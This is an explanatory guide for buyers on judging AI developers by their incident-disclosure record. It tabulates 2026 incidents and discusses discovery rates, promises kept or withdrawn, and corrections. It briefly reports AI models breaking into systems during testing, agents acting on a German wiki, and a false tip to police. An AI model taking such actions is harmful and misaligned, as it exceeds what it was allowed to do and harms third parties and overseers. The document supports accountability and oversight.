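A buyer can learn more from a developer's record over several releases than from any one system card. The record should cover which promises the developer kept, who first found each flaw, how long the developer took to disclose it, and what the developer later corrected. The table shows how a buyer might record some incidents from 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | Who made it public | Time from discovery to publication |
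|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | From April | Anthropic | Anthropic | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic | 9 to 39 days |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic | About 2 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | From May | OpenAI, and separately outside researchers | The researchers and Reuters | Weeks, and OpenAI did not publish first |
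| Four of the cases OpenAI reported in September | Various dates | OpenAI | OpenAI | 38 to 114 days |

The record needs to list two delays separately. The time between an incident and its discovery mostly reflects how hard the developer was looking, while the time between discovery and publication reflects how open the developer is. The last row uses the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. A buyer can check future reports against OpenAI's new publication targets, and can also track how many cases OpenAI classes as complex, because those have no deadline.

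Late reporting isn't limited to these two companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* mentions that Meta and Moonshot AI reported similar incidents months after they happened.

The share of known flaws that a developer found first is more useful for judging its diligence than the total number of known flaws. Suppose outsiders find half of whatever a developer misses. A developer that finds 80 percent of its flaws will have found 89 percent of the known ones, while a developer that finds 20 percent will have found only 33 percent of the known ones. If a buyer thinks a developer is equally likely to be either kind, learning that it found four of its five known flaws raises the chance that it is the careful kind from 50 to 89 percent.

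This works only if outsiders look equally hard at both developers. If they find just 5 percent of what each one misses, the shares are 99 and 83 percent, and the buyer needs many more flaws to tell the developers apart. The flaws also have to be independent. Anthropic found its first three break-ins in a single review, so a buyer shouldn't count them as three separate signs of diligence. The incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August happened in the institute's own tests, where Anthropic had little chance of finding it first.

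When a developer makes a promise, a buyer should write down its exact wording and due date. On September 5 OpenAI promised a disclosure framework within weeks, and it published one on September 16. On July 30 Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI break-in within a week. Anthropic announced the release of that transcript in a September 9 post, so a buyer would want to check whether an earlier version came out on time.

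Buyers should record the promises a developer withdraws separately from those it breaks. Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June. A buyer can record both the dropped commitment and the delay, but the delay is better evidence of caution than of how hard Anthropic searched for misalignment.

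A developer should get credit for corrections it makes unprompted if it explains what it got wrong. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of the break-ins after further tests contradicted it. Calvin noted that Anthropic had also told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later backed away from that explanation. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. A buyer should record the original mistake too, because a developer that often publishes confident explanations before finishing its analysis will probably do so again.

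Public databases can help a buyer start a record, but they need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-written summaries. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes break-ins at three organisations between April and July. The entry is dated September 1, so it omits the fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic disclosed eight days later.
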